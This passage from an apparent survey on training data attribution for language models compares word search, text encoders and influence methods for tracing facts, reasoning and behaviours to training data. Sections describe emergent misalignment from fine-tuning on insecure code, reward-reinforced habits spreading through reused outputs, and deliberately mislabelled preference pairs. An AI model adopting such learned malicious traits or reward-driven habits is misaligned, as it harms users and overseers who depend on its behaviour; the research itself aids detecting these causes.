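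Part of AirRep's lead over LoGra comes from the weighted averaging it uses to score groups of documents. Without that averaging, AirRep scored 19.8, only slightly more than LoGra. A tracing pipeline has to rank individual documents, and for that task the safer conclusion is that AirRep is about as accurate as a good gradient method.

Sun and colleagues report that AirRep processes examples about 80 times as fast as LoGra and needs about a fiftieth of the storage. Preparing it took about 20 hours of fine-tuning on eight graphics processors and another five hours to train the encoder. A version trained on much less data matched a smaller configuration of LoGra and took less total time when there were more than about 475,000 examples to process. The encoder also worked without retraining for models of up to 7 billion parameters from the same family, and for a small Llama model.

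AirRep combines the two stages of the pipeline. Its influence score is a dot product between stored vectors, so a nearest-neighbour index can directly return the documents with the highest predicted influence in the whole corpus, without first choosing candidates by resemblance or computing a gradient for each query. However, the encoder can make poor predictions for data unlike its training data. When Sun and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked example had the same safety label as the query, AirRep was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the general encoder, which is a drawback for anyone investigating harmful behaviour. They suggest that AirRep did worse because it had learned from conversations without harmful content.

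The AirRep paper tests its method only on fine-tuning. Extending the method to pretraining would be difficult because adding or removing 1,000 passages would hardly change a model trained on billions, so the encoder would have little to learn from.

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains an encoder to reproduce the gradient similarities of one fine-tuned model. This takes less compute because it avoids repeated fine-tuning. Preparation took four to eight minutes in the paper's two attribution tests. But the encoder also reproduces the errors in those gradients, which have no curvature correction, and its accuracy drops sharply on unfamiliar data.

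### Topic, style and method

*Focus On Facts* (2026) points out that general encoders combine style and content in one vector. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show whether two texts share a topic or a style. Topic usually affects the score more, since much of an encoder's training rewards it for matching questions to passages about the same thing. Researchers who want to compare styles train separate encoders. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for such encoders, includes one trained on pairs of texts by the same author on different topics, so that it could not match them by topic.

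Methods of reasoning are even harder to search for. A problem about handshakes at a party and one about cables between computers may need the same counting argument, although they share neither words nor a subject. *BRIGHT* (2024) tests this kind of search, for example with the task of finding solved problems that use the same theorem as a new one. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) lists many later benchmarks, including one in which the query and the right document share no words. Stance is also hard to search for, because a text defending a claim and a text attacking it are about the same thing.

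Some evidence suggests that encoders capture more than the subject of fine-tuning examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, using 1,000 random examples for each. They also inspected the nearest neighbours of selected examples by hand, though in only 60 comparisons. BM25 often matched instruction templates that recurred throughout the data. A general encoder, hidden states and gradients tended to group safety refusals with admissions of missing information and statements about knowledge cutoffs, even when the subjects were unrelated. For mathematics and code, neighbours often had the same step-by-step structure.

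The measurements across all the examples are less encouraging for the two-stage pipeline. Schoenegger and Roth tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family, such as two gradient methods. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when a word-matching method was paired with a general encoder. They therefore advise choosing a low-compute filter from the same family as the compute-heavy method that follows it. A random thousand examples may contain few close matches to any one query, so agreement could be better among the top documents of a full corpus. Still, an investigator who filters by meaning before scoring with gradients should not assume that the two rankings will agree.

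### DataDignity

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested whether searches can find the document that supplied a fact when the wording gives less help. The researchers had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that do not exist, then further trained nine models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and variants of them. The nine models could hardly have learned the invented facts anywhere else.

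The article variants include paraphrases, which count as correct results, and "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed for the answer. The researchers asked each model short questions about the articles and gave its answers to the search methods. They also used four altered forms of each question, made by replacing many words with unrelated ones, wrapping the question in a role-play, surrounding it with irrelevant text, or asking it indirectly.

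The eleven baselines were nine searches with text encoders and two with MinHash, which estimates the overall overlap between two texts. None used BM25. MinHash found almost nothing, but it compares a short answer with a whole article and gives no extra weight to rare names, so its failure is weak evidence against lexical retrieval in general.

Li and colleagues proposed two methods, SteerFuse and ScoringModel. SteerFuse combines search by a general encoder, SBERT, with a score computed from the language model's hidden states. To get this score, it averages the hidden states over a document to get a direction, adds up the output-layer vectors for the answer's tokens, and measures the cosine similarity between the two. This assumes that a document's direction pushes the model towards the answer the document supports. ScoringModel is a small network trained on answers with known sources to rank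 the true source above other documents, including anti-documents.

The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one correct document appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models. "Best baseline" means the best of the eleven baselines for each model and question type.

| Question | Best baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
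| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

Changing the question clearly worsens the results of every method, and all of them fail on indirect questions. When words in the question were replaced, searching with the answer alone often worked better than searching with the question and answer together. Investigators may therefore get better results by leaving out a garbled or misleading prompt.

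The case for signals from inside the model is weaker than it looks from the averages. Li and colleagues credit the text search with about 96% of SteerFuse's gain from combining the two signals. On clean questions, SteerFuse averaged 69.0% for five of the models, and the best baseline averaged 68.7%. For the other four, SteerFuse averaged 69.5% but the best baseline only 39.5%. The articles and questions were the same, so something about how the baseline searches handled those four models' answers or documents may explain most of SteerFuse's apparent lead. The same gap between the two groups of models inflates ScoringModel's advantage, which on clean questions was about 8 points for the first five and 38 for the other four.

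Hidden states did help when words in the questions had been replaced. A version of ScoringModel that used only hidden states found more than three times as many sources as one that used only text vectors. But ScoringModel has to be trained on answers whose sources are already known, and few people investigating real corpora have such answers.

DataDignity measures whether a document supports an answer, not whether it influenced the model. An anti-document could have strengthened the model's association with a name and still count as a wrong result. Li and colleagues therefore warn against treating a high rank as proof that a document caused an answer.

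### Which search for which behaviour

Kachler and colleagues compared the methods more directly in two tests. In one, each method had to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations, and in the other, the training examples that stated a false fact. The score for toxic examples is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one. LESS is a gradient method.

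| Method | Toxic examples | False facts, Recall@50 | False facts, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| General encoder | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Hidden states | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Influcoder | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| LESS | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The general encoder was much better than BM25 at finding toxic examples, which are similar in character but vary in vocabulary. For facts, the encoder usually ranked its first correct example higher, but BM25 found more correct examples overall. This gives BM25 a slight advantage in selecting candidates for facts, since a candidate set should contain as many correct examples as possible.

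The next table suggests where to start for different behaviours and what kind of evidence supports each suggestion.

| Behaviour | Search to try first | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare fact | Shared words, then meaning | A rare name narrows the corpus, and meaning adds paraphrases | Attribution tests and ordinary search |
| Common fact | Both, with duplicates grouped | Many pages state it in many ways | Reasoning only |
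| Quotation | Exact matching | The wording itself is the target | Follows from the task |
| Reasoning method | Both, plus a random sample | The right examples may share neither words nor subject | Mostly ordinary search |
| Tone | A style encoder | General encoders mostly match the subject | Tests of style encoders, not attribution |
| Refusal | Meaning or hidden states | Refusals of different requests share few rare words | A small attribution study |

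Searching by shared words may also work better for small models than for large ones. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* found that shared tokens accounted for much of the influence in a small model, whereas Grosse and colleagues found more abstract similarities in a large one.

### Joining two ranked lists

BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, so adding them together makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only the ranks. A document's score is

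score(d) = 1 / (60 + rank by words) + 1 / (60 + rank by meaning)

and a document that is missing from a list gets nothing for it. The constant 60 is a common choice that stops the first few places from dominating. Suppose each search returns 10,000 documents from the corpus of a million, with these invented ranks:

| | Document | Rank by words | Rank by meaning | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
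| A | Curie was born in Warsaw | 1 | 1 | 0.0328 |
| C | Curie's research | 40 | 30 | 0.0211 |
| B | Paraphrase of the fact | Missing | 4 | 0.0156 |
| D | Districts of Warsaw | 600 | 900 | 0.0026 |
| E | Anna Nowak, born in Kraków | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.0006 |

Although B supports the answer and C does not, C ranks higher because both searches found it. A document that is first in one list and missing from the other scores 0.0164, slightly less than a document that is 60th in both. The method favours documents that both searches found, even though the purpose of the second search is to find what the first one missed.

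In ordinary search, fusion does not always improve the top of the list. Wang and colleagues used it to gather candidates, but its MRR over the top ten results was 0.568, compared with 0.593 for BM25 alone. The evidence on fusion for attribution is limited. In the DataDignity experiments, Li and colleagues got similar results from reciprocal rank fusion and from a method that rescales the scores before combining them.

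The order of the candidates doesn't matter at this stage if an influence method will re-rank them. An investigator can then skip the formula and take the top 5,000 documents from each list, which would keep all five documents in the table.

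## Why relevant documents and influential documents differ

A pipeline that retrieves documents before scoring their influence relies on the assumption that the documents with the most influence on an output also resemble it. When comparing attribution methods, Schoenegger and Roth similarly assume that training on an example that resembles the query is more likely to lower the query's loss than training on an unrelated one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* goes further by using similarity in place of influence, because inverting the Hessian is impractical at its model's size.

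The assumption that relevant documents are also influential often holds. In a presentation of their work, Chang and colleagues trace the statement that the painter Jacques-Louis David was born in Paris, and TrackStar's top result from C4 is a short biography that gives the same birthplace. Measuring how often the assumption holds requires a method that can rank a whole corpus without first narrowing it by search, and TrackStar can do this.

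### TrackStar's fact-tracing experiments

Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and traced 5,415 facts, using queries such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". The facts came from T-REx, a dataset that links facts to Wikipedia sentences expressing them. Every query ended with the correct answer, even for the 1,600 or so facts that the model got wrong.

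In the first experiment, each method searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, an average of 2.5 of which supported each fact. The model had trained on C4, not this collection, so the experiment measures what the sentences could teach the model rather than what it had learned from them. In the second experiment, the methods searched the 365 million passages of C4 itself. These passages have no labels, so a separate model judged whether each one supported the fact. People checked 200 of its judgements and found about one in eight wrong.

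MRR and Recall@10 measure how well a method finds supporting documents. To measure influence, Chang and colleagues used the tail-patch test. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. If this step raised the probability of "Warsaw" from 40% to 41%, the passage would score +1%. A method's tail-patch score is the average for its top ten passages across all the queries.

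Gecko, in the table below, is a general text encoder.

| Method | Wikipedia MRR | Wikipedia Recall@10 | Wikipedia tail-patch | C4 MRR | C4 Recall@10 | C4 tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |
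| Sentences labelled as supporting | | | +0.52% | | | |

Text search was better at finding supporting passages. In C4, BM25's top ten results included one for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as training on BM25's. Both advantages remained when Chang and colleagues reworded the prompts.

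In the last row, the sentences that T-REx labels as supporting had less effect than the ones TrackStar chose. A search-first pipeline would therefore have missed sentences with more influence, even if it had found every supporting one.

### How far to trust the tail-patch test

Methods that compare gradients can score poorly on the tail-patch test, even though one training step changes the query's loss by roughly the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's. When Chang and colleagues removed the unit normalisation and the curvature matrix from TrackStar, leaving something close to this dot product, its score on C4 fell to +0.04%.

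The timing of the test is a more serious problem because the test, like influence scores from the final checkpoint, can miss what the model learned from a passage earlier in training.

The Wikipedia results show signs of this. For facts that the model already got right, TrackStar's sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.69% and the labelled supporting sentences raised it by 0.32%, less than half as much. For facts that it got wrong, the increases were 1.42% and 1.10%, so the supporting sentences had more than three-quarters of the effect of TrackStar's. Because they come closer when the model still has the fact to learn, the overall gap probably understates how much they contributed during training, although TrackStar's sentences had the larger effect in both cases.

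### What the influential passages contain

Chang and colleagues also examined TrackStar's top ten passages from C4. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the results supported the fact. Another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. Across all the facts, 62% of the results contained at least part of the answer's name.

Some of the partial matches make sense as evidence. For the claim that Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch, the top passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam. For the claim that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage is a biography of an unrelated professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia and predicted the country's capital. For "Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney", the top passage is about Gerlaw, a place named after Robert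 Gerlaw. Like the notice about Anna Nowak in the toy corpus, it has the same sentence form as the claim but doesn't contain the fact.

Other results look like mistakes. The top passage for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit is about a comics and gaming podcast. Chang and colleagues found that irrelevant results were often long or repetitive, and suspect that many small, barely relevant contributions added up to a high score.

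A search for the source of an error is likely to return many partial matches. When Chang and colleagues traced the model's wrong answers, only 7.1% of the top passages supported them, and many of those "wrong" answers were correct in another sense. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". Far more of the passages were partial matches, which suggests that the model was often guessing from names and associations. In such cases, there may be no document that contains the error.

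### Whether the gap closes in larger models

TrackStar's MRR rose as the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as they trained on more text. Chang and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on passages that state the facts. This is encouraging for search, but the gap between support and influence remained in their largest model.

By contrast, Grosse and colleagues found that the influential sequences for their largest model shared the query's themes more than its words. Both findings could be right, because a larger model might learn facts mainly from documents that state them but learn how an assistant behaves from text with no obvious connection to assistants. Gradients from a better model may also be less noisy, which would raise TrackStar's MRR without any change in what the model relies on.

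### Methods and answers in mathematical reasoning

For questions that require reasoning, the influential documents resemble the query even less. Ruis and colleagues took the 500 most influential documents for each query from a sample of 5 million and checked whether they contained the answer. They had a more capable model read the documents and checked its findings by hand. For mathematical problems, they also counted an answer as present if its steps were spread over several documents.

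| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical problems with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Ruis and colleagues attribute the larger model's lower factual figure to the more obscure questions it was asked, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

Missing documents don't fully explain the low figures for mathematics. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps in sampled documents outside the top 500. A page containing "7 − 4 = 3" can apparently have little influence on how a model calculates (7 − 4) × 7.

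The highly ranked documents often showed a method instead. For problems about the slope of a line through two points, documents that explained the calculation in code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question about the slope formula. Neither would need to share any numbers with the problem, so BM25 would be a poor way to find them. It gives the most weight to rare words, and a specific number is often rarer than "slope", so it would tend to favour pages that happened to contain the same numbers.

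Ruis and colleagues tested whether similar wording explained why the same documents influenced different slope problems. They used control questions that looked like the mathematical problems but needed no reasoning. The controls mostly did not share influential documents in this way, although the formatting of the worked steps seemed to explain some of the original effect.

Word search would also have trouble with some of the factual questions, because documents containing the answer were often in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese.

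The main objection is that the sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens. The models may have relied on rare documents outside it, in which case the rankings describe documents of little importance. Ruis and colleagues reply that the top documents were clearly relevant to the problems, and that a model is unlikely to need rare documents to learn subtraction and multiplication of small numbers. This is convincing for simple arithmetic, but the models that wrote the answers had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, and the study did not score the fine-tuning data. Worked examples in that data could also have influenced the answers.

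### Filtering a property out of the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues trained a second model without the documents in question, which neither earlier study did. They then traced only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

Researchers ranked training sentences by contrast, meaning a sentence's influence on a correct example minus its influence on an incorrect version. Both versions of "The boy hurt himself/herself" mention a boy and an injury, so the subtraction should cancel the influence due to that shared content and leave the influence due to the choice of pronoun.

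The next table shows the share of the top ten sentences that contained the target pattern, for models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Pattern | Correct and incorrect versions | K-FAC | TrackStar | Plain gradients | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 85.5% | 77.8% | 76.7% | Below K-FAC |
| Words that need a negative or similar context | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 50.9% | 45.2% | 34.5% | Below K-FAC |
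| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 50.4% | 15.4% | 37.1% | About the same as K-FAC |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30.3% | 20.1% | 11.9% | 100% |

The test almost guarantees BM25's perfect score on reflexives, because Sindlinger and colleagues identified the relevant sentences by looking for words such as "himself", and the contrast leaves BM25 with little else to match. K-FAC's results without reflexives were not necessarily wrong. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could still help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". K-FAC returned a larger share of sentences with reflexives for models trained on less text, which is some evidence that indirect examples matter more as training data grows.

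For facts on Wikipedia, no influence method exceeded 26%, and BM25 did worse than the best of them. Contrast hurts BM25 here because subtracting the score for "Marie Curie was born in Vienna" from the score for "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" cancels her name and leaves only the two cities. In the toy corpus, the page on the districts of Warsaw, which mentions the city four times, would then score 5.0, while document A, which states the fact, would score only 4.7. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences for the correct statement alone. The weak result is therefore little evidence of how BM25 performs in ordinary fact tracing, where there is usually no incorrect statement to subtract.

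Sindlinger and colleagues also examined K-FAC's top ten results for Wikipedia facts. Only 19% of the sentences named both entities, such as Paris and France, while 66% named just one. Some of the others used the same relation with different entities, or with none. About 22% of the results were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute their presence to unit normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

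### Noisy scores or indirect evidence

Noise in the influence scores is one explanation for these results. The podcast page and the date fragments are hard to explain otherwise. The methods also gave different results for the same model, with K-FAC's precision more than three times TrackStar's for word order in questions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting (2026)* cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the training data.

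Some of the gap between support and influence seems to come from noise in the influence estimates. As Chang and colleagues added corrections to a plain gradient method, its MRR on the Wikipedia sentences rose from 0.064 to 0.365 and its tail-patch score from +0.35% to +0.90%. Better influence estimates therefore also brought more supporting sentences to the top, and further improvements might do the same.

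The other explanation is that models learn from indirect evidence. The tail-patch results support this because they come from an actual training step rather than another estimate. If TrackStar's non-supporting passages were mostly noise, training on them should have lowered its score, yet the passages it retrieved had more effect than the labelled evidence.

Sindlinger and colleagues' filtered models provide separate support. The full Wikipedia model got 659 of the tested facts right. The filtered model still got 398 (about 60%) of these right, although its training data should have contained no sentence naming both entities. Random guessing would almost never succeed, since a model had to choose the right answer from a list under three wordings. But a model could often succeed by favouring common answers, and the filter may have missed unusual forms of some names. The filtered model also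 got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong, so part of the difference between them is unrelated to the missing sentences.

Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier studies with mixed results on whether models can learn grammar from indirect examples. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus and found that models still learned the construction from related ones. Oba and colleagues found that models learned how to use invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

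Noise explains many of the oddest results, but it cannot alone explain the tail-patch results or the facts that survived filtering. Indirect evidence probably explains much of the gap between relevant and influential documents, at least for facts.

If influence scores were mostly noisy, first searching for documents that resemble the query would help, because it would remove irrelevant documents that had scored highly by accident. Scoring only this small candidate set might even give a better final list than scoring the whole corpus.

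If models learn from indirect evidence, requiring documents to mention both entities in a fact removes real causes. A search with this requirement could have kept at most 19% of K-FAC's top results for Wikipedia facts. Accepting either entity would raise the limit to 85%, but a country such as France appears in tens of thousands of sentences, and BM25 scores give little basis for ranking those that mention it once.

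It therefore makes sense to run several searches for each query: one for the whole statement, one for each entity, one for the form of the sentence and, for a calculation, one for the method. A random sample of the training data would show whether the searches together miss any influential documents. If they do, the investigator can run a tail-patch test on the missed documents, or retrain without them, before deciding whether their influence scores are errors.

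### Tracing a trait instead of a sentence

The query may also be part of the problem. Someone who wants to know why a model gives malicious advice has to choose a particular piece of advice to trace, and the model's loss on that advice depends on every word in it. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that this favours training examples that match the query superficially. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, whereas their method linked it to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

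Concept Influence starts from a direction v in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the trait. The researchers can find it, for example, by training a simple classifier on the activations. The strength of the trait in a text q is

s(q) = v · a(q)

where a(q) is the activation vector at one layer. They then use the gradient of s in the influence formula instead of the gradient of the loss:

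score(z, q) = −∇s(q) · H⁻¹ g(z)

The minus sign gives positive scores to training examples that strengthen the trait. The calculation still needs a query, but the query's exact wording should matter less.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. They ranked fine-tuning examples, removed the highest or lowest ranked, retrained the model, and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. Concept Influence separated the harmful examples from the benign ones better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training only on the examples it ranked highest could make a model much worse than training on everything. With insecure code, the score rose about tenfold, from about 1 out of 100.

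The advantage was less clear on OASST1, a dataset of real conversations with an assistant. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept only a very small share of the data, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did better when they kept more than 10%.

Concept Influence takes as long as an ordinary influence function, but Kowal and colleagues also derive a fast approximation, the vector filter, that could serve as a search stage. It scores a training example by v · a(z), the strength of the trait in the example itself. It needs no gradients, and processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. At those speeds, scoring the Tulu 3 dataset would take about 15 hours with the filter and more than 12 days with influence functions. On OASST1, the filter gave the best results of any method.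 A model trained on the 5% of examples it rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and its "evil" score was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

The vector filter searches for a trait rather than similar wording, so it could find the conversations about cooking or tax that taught a model to agree too easily. But it still relies on the assumption that the examples responsible for a trait display it. It sometimes failed completely on a dataset of school mathematics problems with mistakes in the solutions. Training on those solutions made the model's other answers more malicious, although the solutions themselves were not malicious. Gradient methods were more reliable on this dataset because they estimate how training on an example changes the model, whether or not the example displays the trait.

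## Tracing a behaviour to the right stage of training

In the tests of Concept Influence, the researchers knew the behaviour came from fine-tuning because they had done the fine-tuning themselves. Someone investigating a finished assistant usually has to work out first whether to search the pretraining text, the fine-tuning conversations, the preference pairs or the reinforcement learning data.

Searching all the training stages together works badly because they differ so much in size. The main pretraining stage of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model used 3.9 trillion tokens, according to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which compares OLMo 2 checkpoints. Its preference training used 378,341 pairs of answers. A random sample of one million of OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents would include only about 120 of those pairs.

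Influence scores from different training stages shouldn't be ranked together. The influence formula includes a factor of 1/n, where n is the number of examples in the dataset. Researchers drop this factor because it is the same for every example in a dataset, but it differs between stages. If a preference pair and a pretraining document had equal scores without it, the estimated effect of removing the pair would be more than 8,000 times as large.

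Each stage also starts from the parameters the previous one produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the stages of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 in order: mid-training, fine-tuning, preference training and two rounds of reinforcement learning, each with its own data. A passage seen in pretraining therefore acted on parameters that later stages have changed.

### What counts as an example at each stage

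The gradient of a pretraining passage comes from the loss on every token, while the gradient of a fine-tuning conversation usually comes from the loss on the assistant's tokens alone. The user's messages still affect the gradient, because the model predicts the assistant's replies from them, but training doesn't teach the model to write those messages. A search engine that indexes whole conversations can return one that matches the query only in the user's messages.

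A preference pair has a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, compares the model with a frozen copy from before preference training. If p is the probability under the current model and p₀ the probability under the copy, the margin is

m = β [log (p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))]

where β is a constant. The margin is positive if training has made the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(m), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, derives the gradient:

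g = −β σ(−m) [∇log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇log p(y⁻ | x)]

A training step therefore follows the difference between the two answers. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that the weight σ(−m) is 1/2 for every pair at the start and shrinks as the margin grows. At m = 3 it is 0.047, less than a tenth of its starting value. A pair that the model has learned thoroughly can have a tiny gradient at the final checkpoint, so it makes sense to compute gradients at earlier checkpoints as well.

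Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair reverses the direction of the gradient without changing the text. BM25 or a general encoder applied to the whole pair would give both versions the same score, even though one teaches the model to refuse a request and the other teaches it to comply.

Some developers use preference pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then train the language model to earn high scores. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to reward models. They swapped 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 pairs to favour longer answers. They then measured each pair's influence on the reward model's loss on a separate set in which the better answer was also concise. High influence on the loss identified the altered pairs better than GPT-4o or several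 outlier detectors did. In the unaltered dataset, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. These scores measure each pair's effect on the reward model, so tracing an assistant's behaviour to a pair would also require following that effect through reinforcement learning.

### Why reinforcement learning fits badly

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it trains on. Removing one answer changes the parameters, which changes the answers the model later writes and trains on. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) calls this a circular dependency between data and model. Ordinary influence functions assume a fixed dataset. TracIn follows the order of training but ignores how removing an answer would change later data. A search engine can index these answers only if the developer saved them.

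Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, avoid the circularity by scoring answers within one round of training. Each training example is an episode, which includes the prompt, the answer, its reward and an estimate for each token of how much better the outcome was than expected. They score each episode by the dot product of its gradient with the average gradient of reference solutions that people prefer, and discard episodes with negative scores before the update. This filtering improved results on mathematics, physics and social reasoning. But a score computed within one round can be misleading about an episode's later effects.

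In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe two samples from a simulated moon landing that looked harmful in the short term but helped in the long run. They extend the leave-one-out definition to reinforcement learning, so that a sample's influence is the change at the end of training when the sample is removed from one update and the rest of training is replayed, including the generation of new data. Their estimator follows the resulting parameter shift through all later updates, with one term for the shift's effect on how those updates change the parameters and another for its effect on the data the model generates.

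The data term hardly mattered in tests on two simulated robots. The correlation with real retraining was 0.192 and 0.218 with both terms, and 0.191 and 0.218 without the data term. TracIn's correlations were only 0.055 and 0.138. This is encouraging because the simpler version takes less computation, but the comparison covered just two consecutive rounds. A language model may go through thousands of updates, which gives small changes in what it writes more time to accumulate.

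Sometimes a behaviour traces back to a reward rather than a training example. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. It then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, outputs with the words scored higher on the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style.

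The habit also spread to conversations without that personality, and many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained the words. OpenAI describes a loop in which developers reuse a model's rewarded outputs as fine-tuning data. A search of the fine-tuning data alone would have found examples that probably reinforced the habit, but not the reward that started it.

### Following pretraining data through fine-tuning

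One way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a pretraining passage is to compute the passage's gradient and the curvature at the fine-tuned parameters. This treats training as a single stage and ignores how fine-tuning changed the parameters. It also can't be done if fine-tuning replaced the output layer, for instance to turn a language model into a classifier, because the new model no longer predicts tokens.

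*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) proposed connecting the stages mathematically. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, extended the idea to language models in which fine-tuning changes all the parameters. They assume that the fine-tuned parameters θ_ft stay close to the pretrained ones, θ_pt, and represent this by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

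L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

The constant α sets how strongly the penalty pulls the parameters back. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero:

∇L_ft(θ_ft) + α (θ_ft − θ_pt) = 0

If a pretraining passage z had slightly more weight, θ_pt would shift, and θ_ft would have to shift too. Differentiating gives

(H_ft + αI) dθ_ft = α dθ_pt

where H_ft is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and αI adds α to each diagonal entry. The ordinary influence function already gives the shift in θ_pt as −H_pt⁻¹ g_pt(z) per unit of extra weight. Putting the two together and dropping constants gives a score with two curvature corrections:

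score(z, q) = g_ft(q) · (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ g_pt(z)

The passage's gradient, g_pt(z), comes from the pretrained model, and the query's gradient comes from the fine-tuned one. H_pt⁻¹ acts on g_pt(z) first and accounts for the rest of the pretraining data. The second inverse accounts for the fine-tuning data, which can overwrite what the model learned from the passage.

In the two-parameter example from the discussion of curvature, document A scored 1.5 and document B scored 2. Suppose fine-tuning has curvature 0.1 along the first parameter and 2 along the second, and α is 0.1. The share of a pretraining shift that survives fine-tuning is α/(curvature + α), which is 0.1/0.2 = 50% for the first parameter and 0.1/2.1 = 4.8% for the second. A's score falls to 0.75 and B's to 0.095, so B had more influence than A on the pretrained model but has much less on the fine-tuned one.

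Bao and colleagues checked the assumption on two pairs of models and found that fine-tuning had moved the parameters by at most 8% of the length of the pretrained parameter vector. Distance alone is weak evidence, though, because Li and colleagues found that harmless and harmful data moved Llama 2 equally far. Real fine-tuning often has no such penalty, so the formula describes an idealised version.

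For each training stage, the method separately fits EK-FAC, the curvature approximation that Grosse and colleagues used. Bao and colleagues score only the passages whose sentence embeddings are closest to the query's. They prefer this to word search because they expect passages with a similar meaning to be more relevant and easier to interpret.

### Fact tracing and fortune cookies

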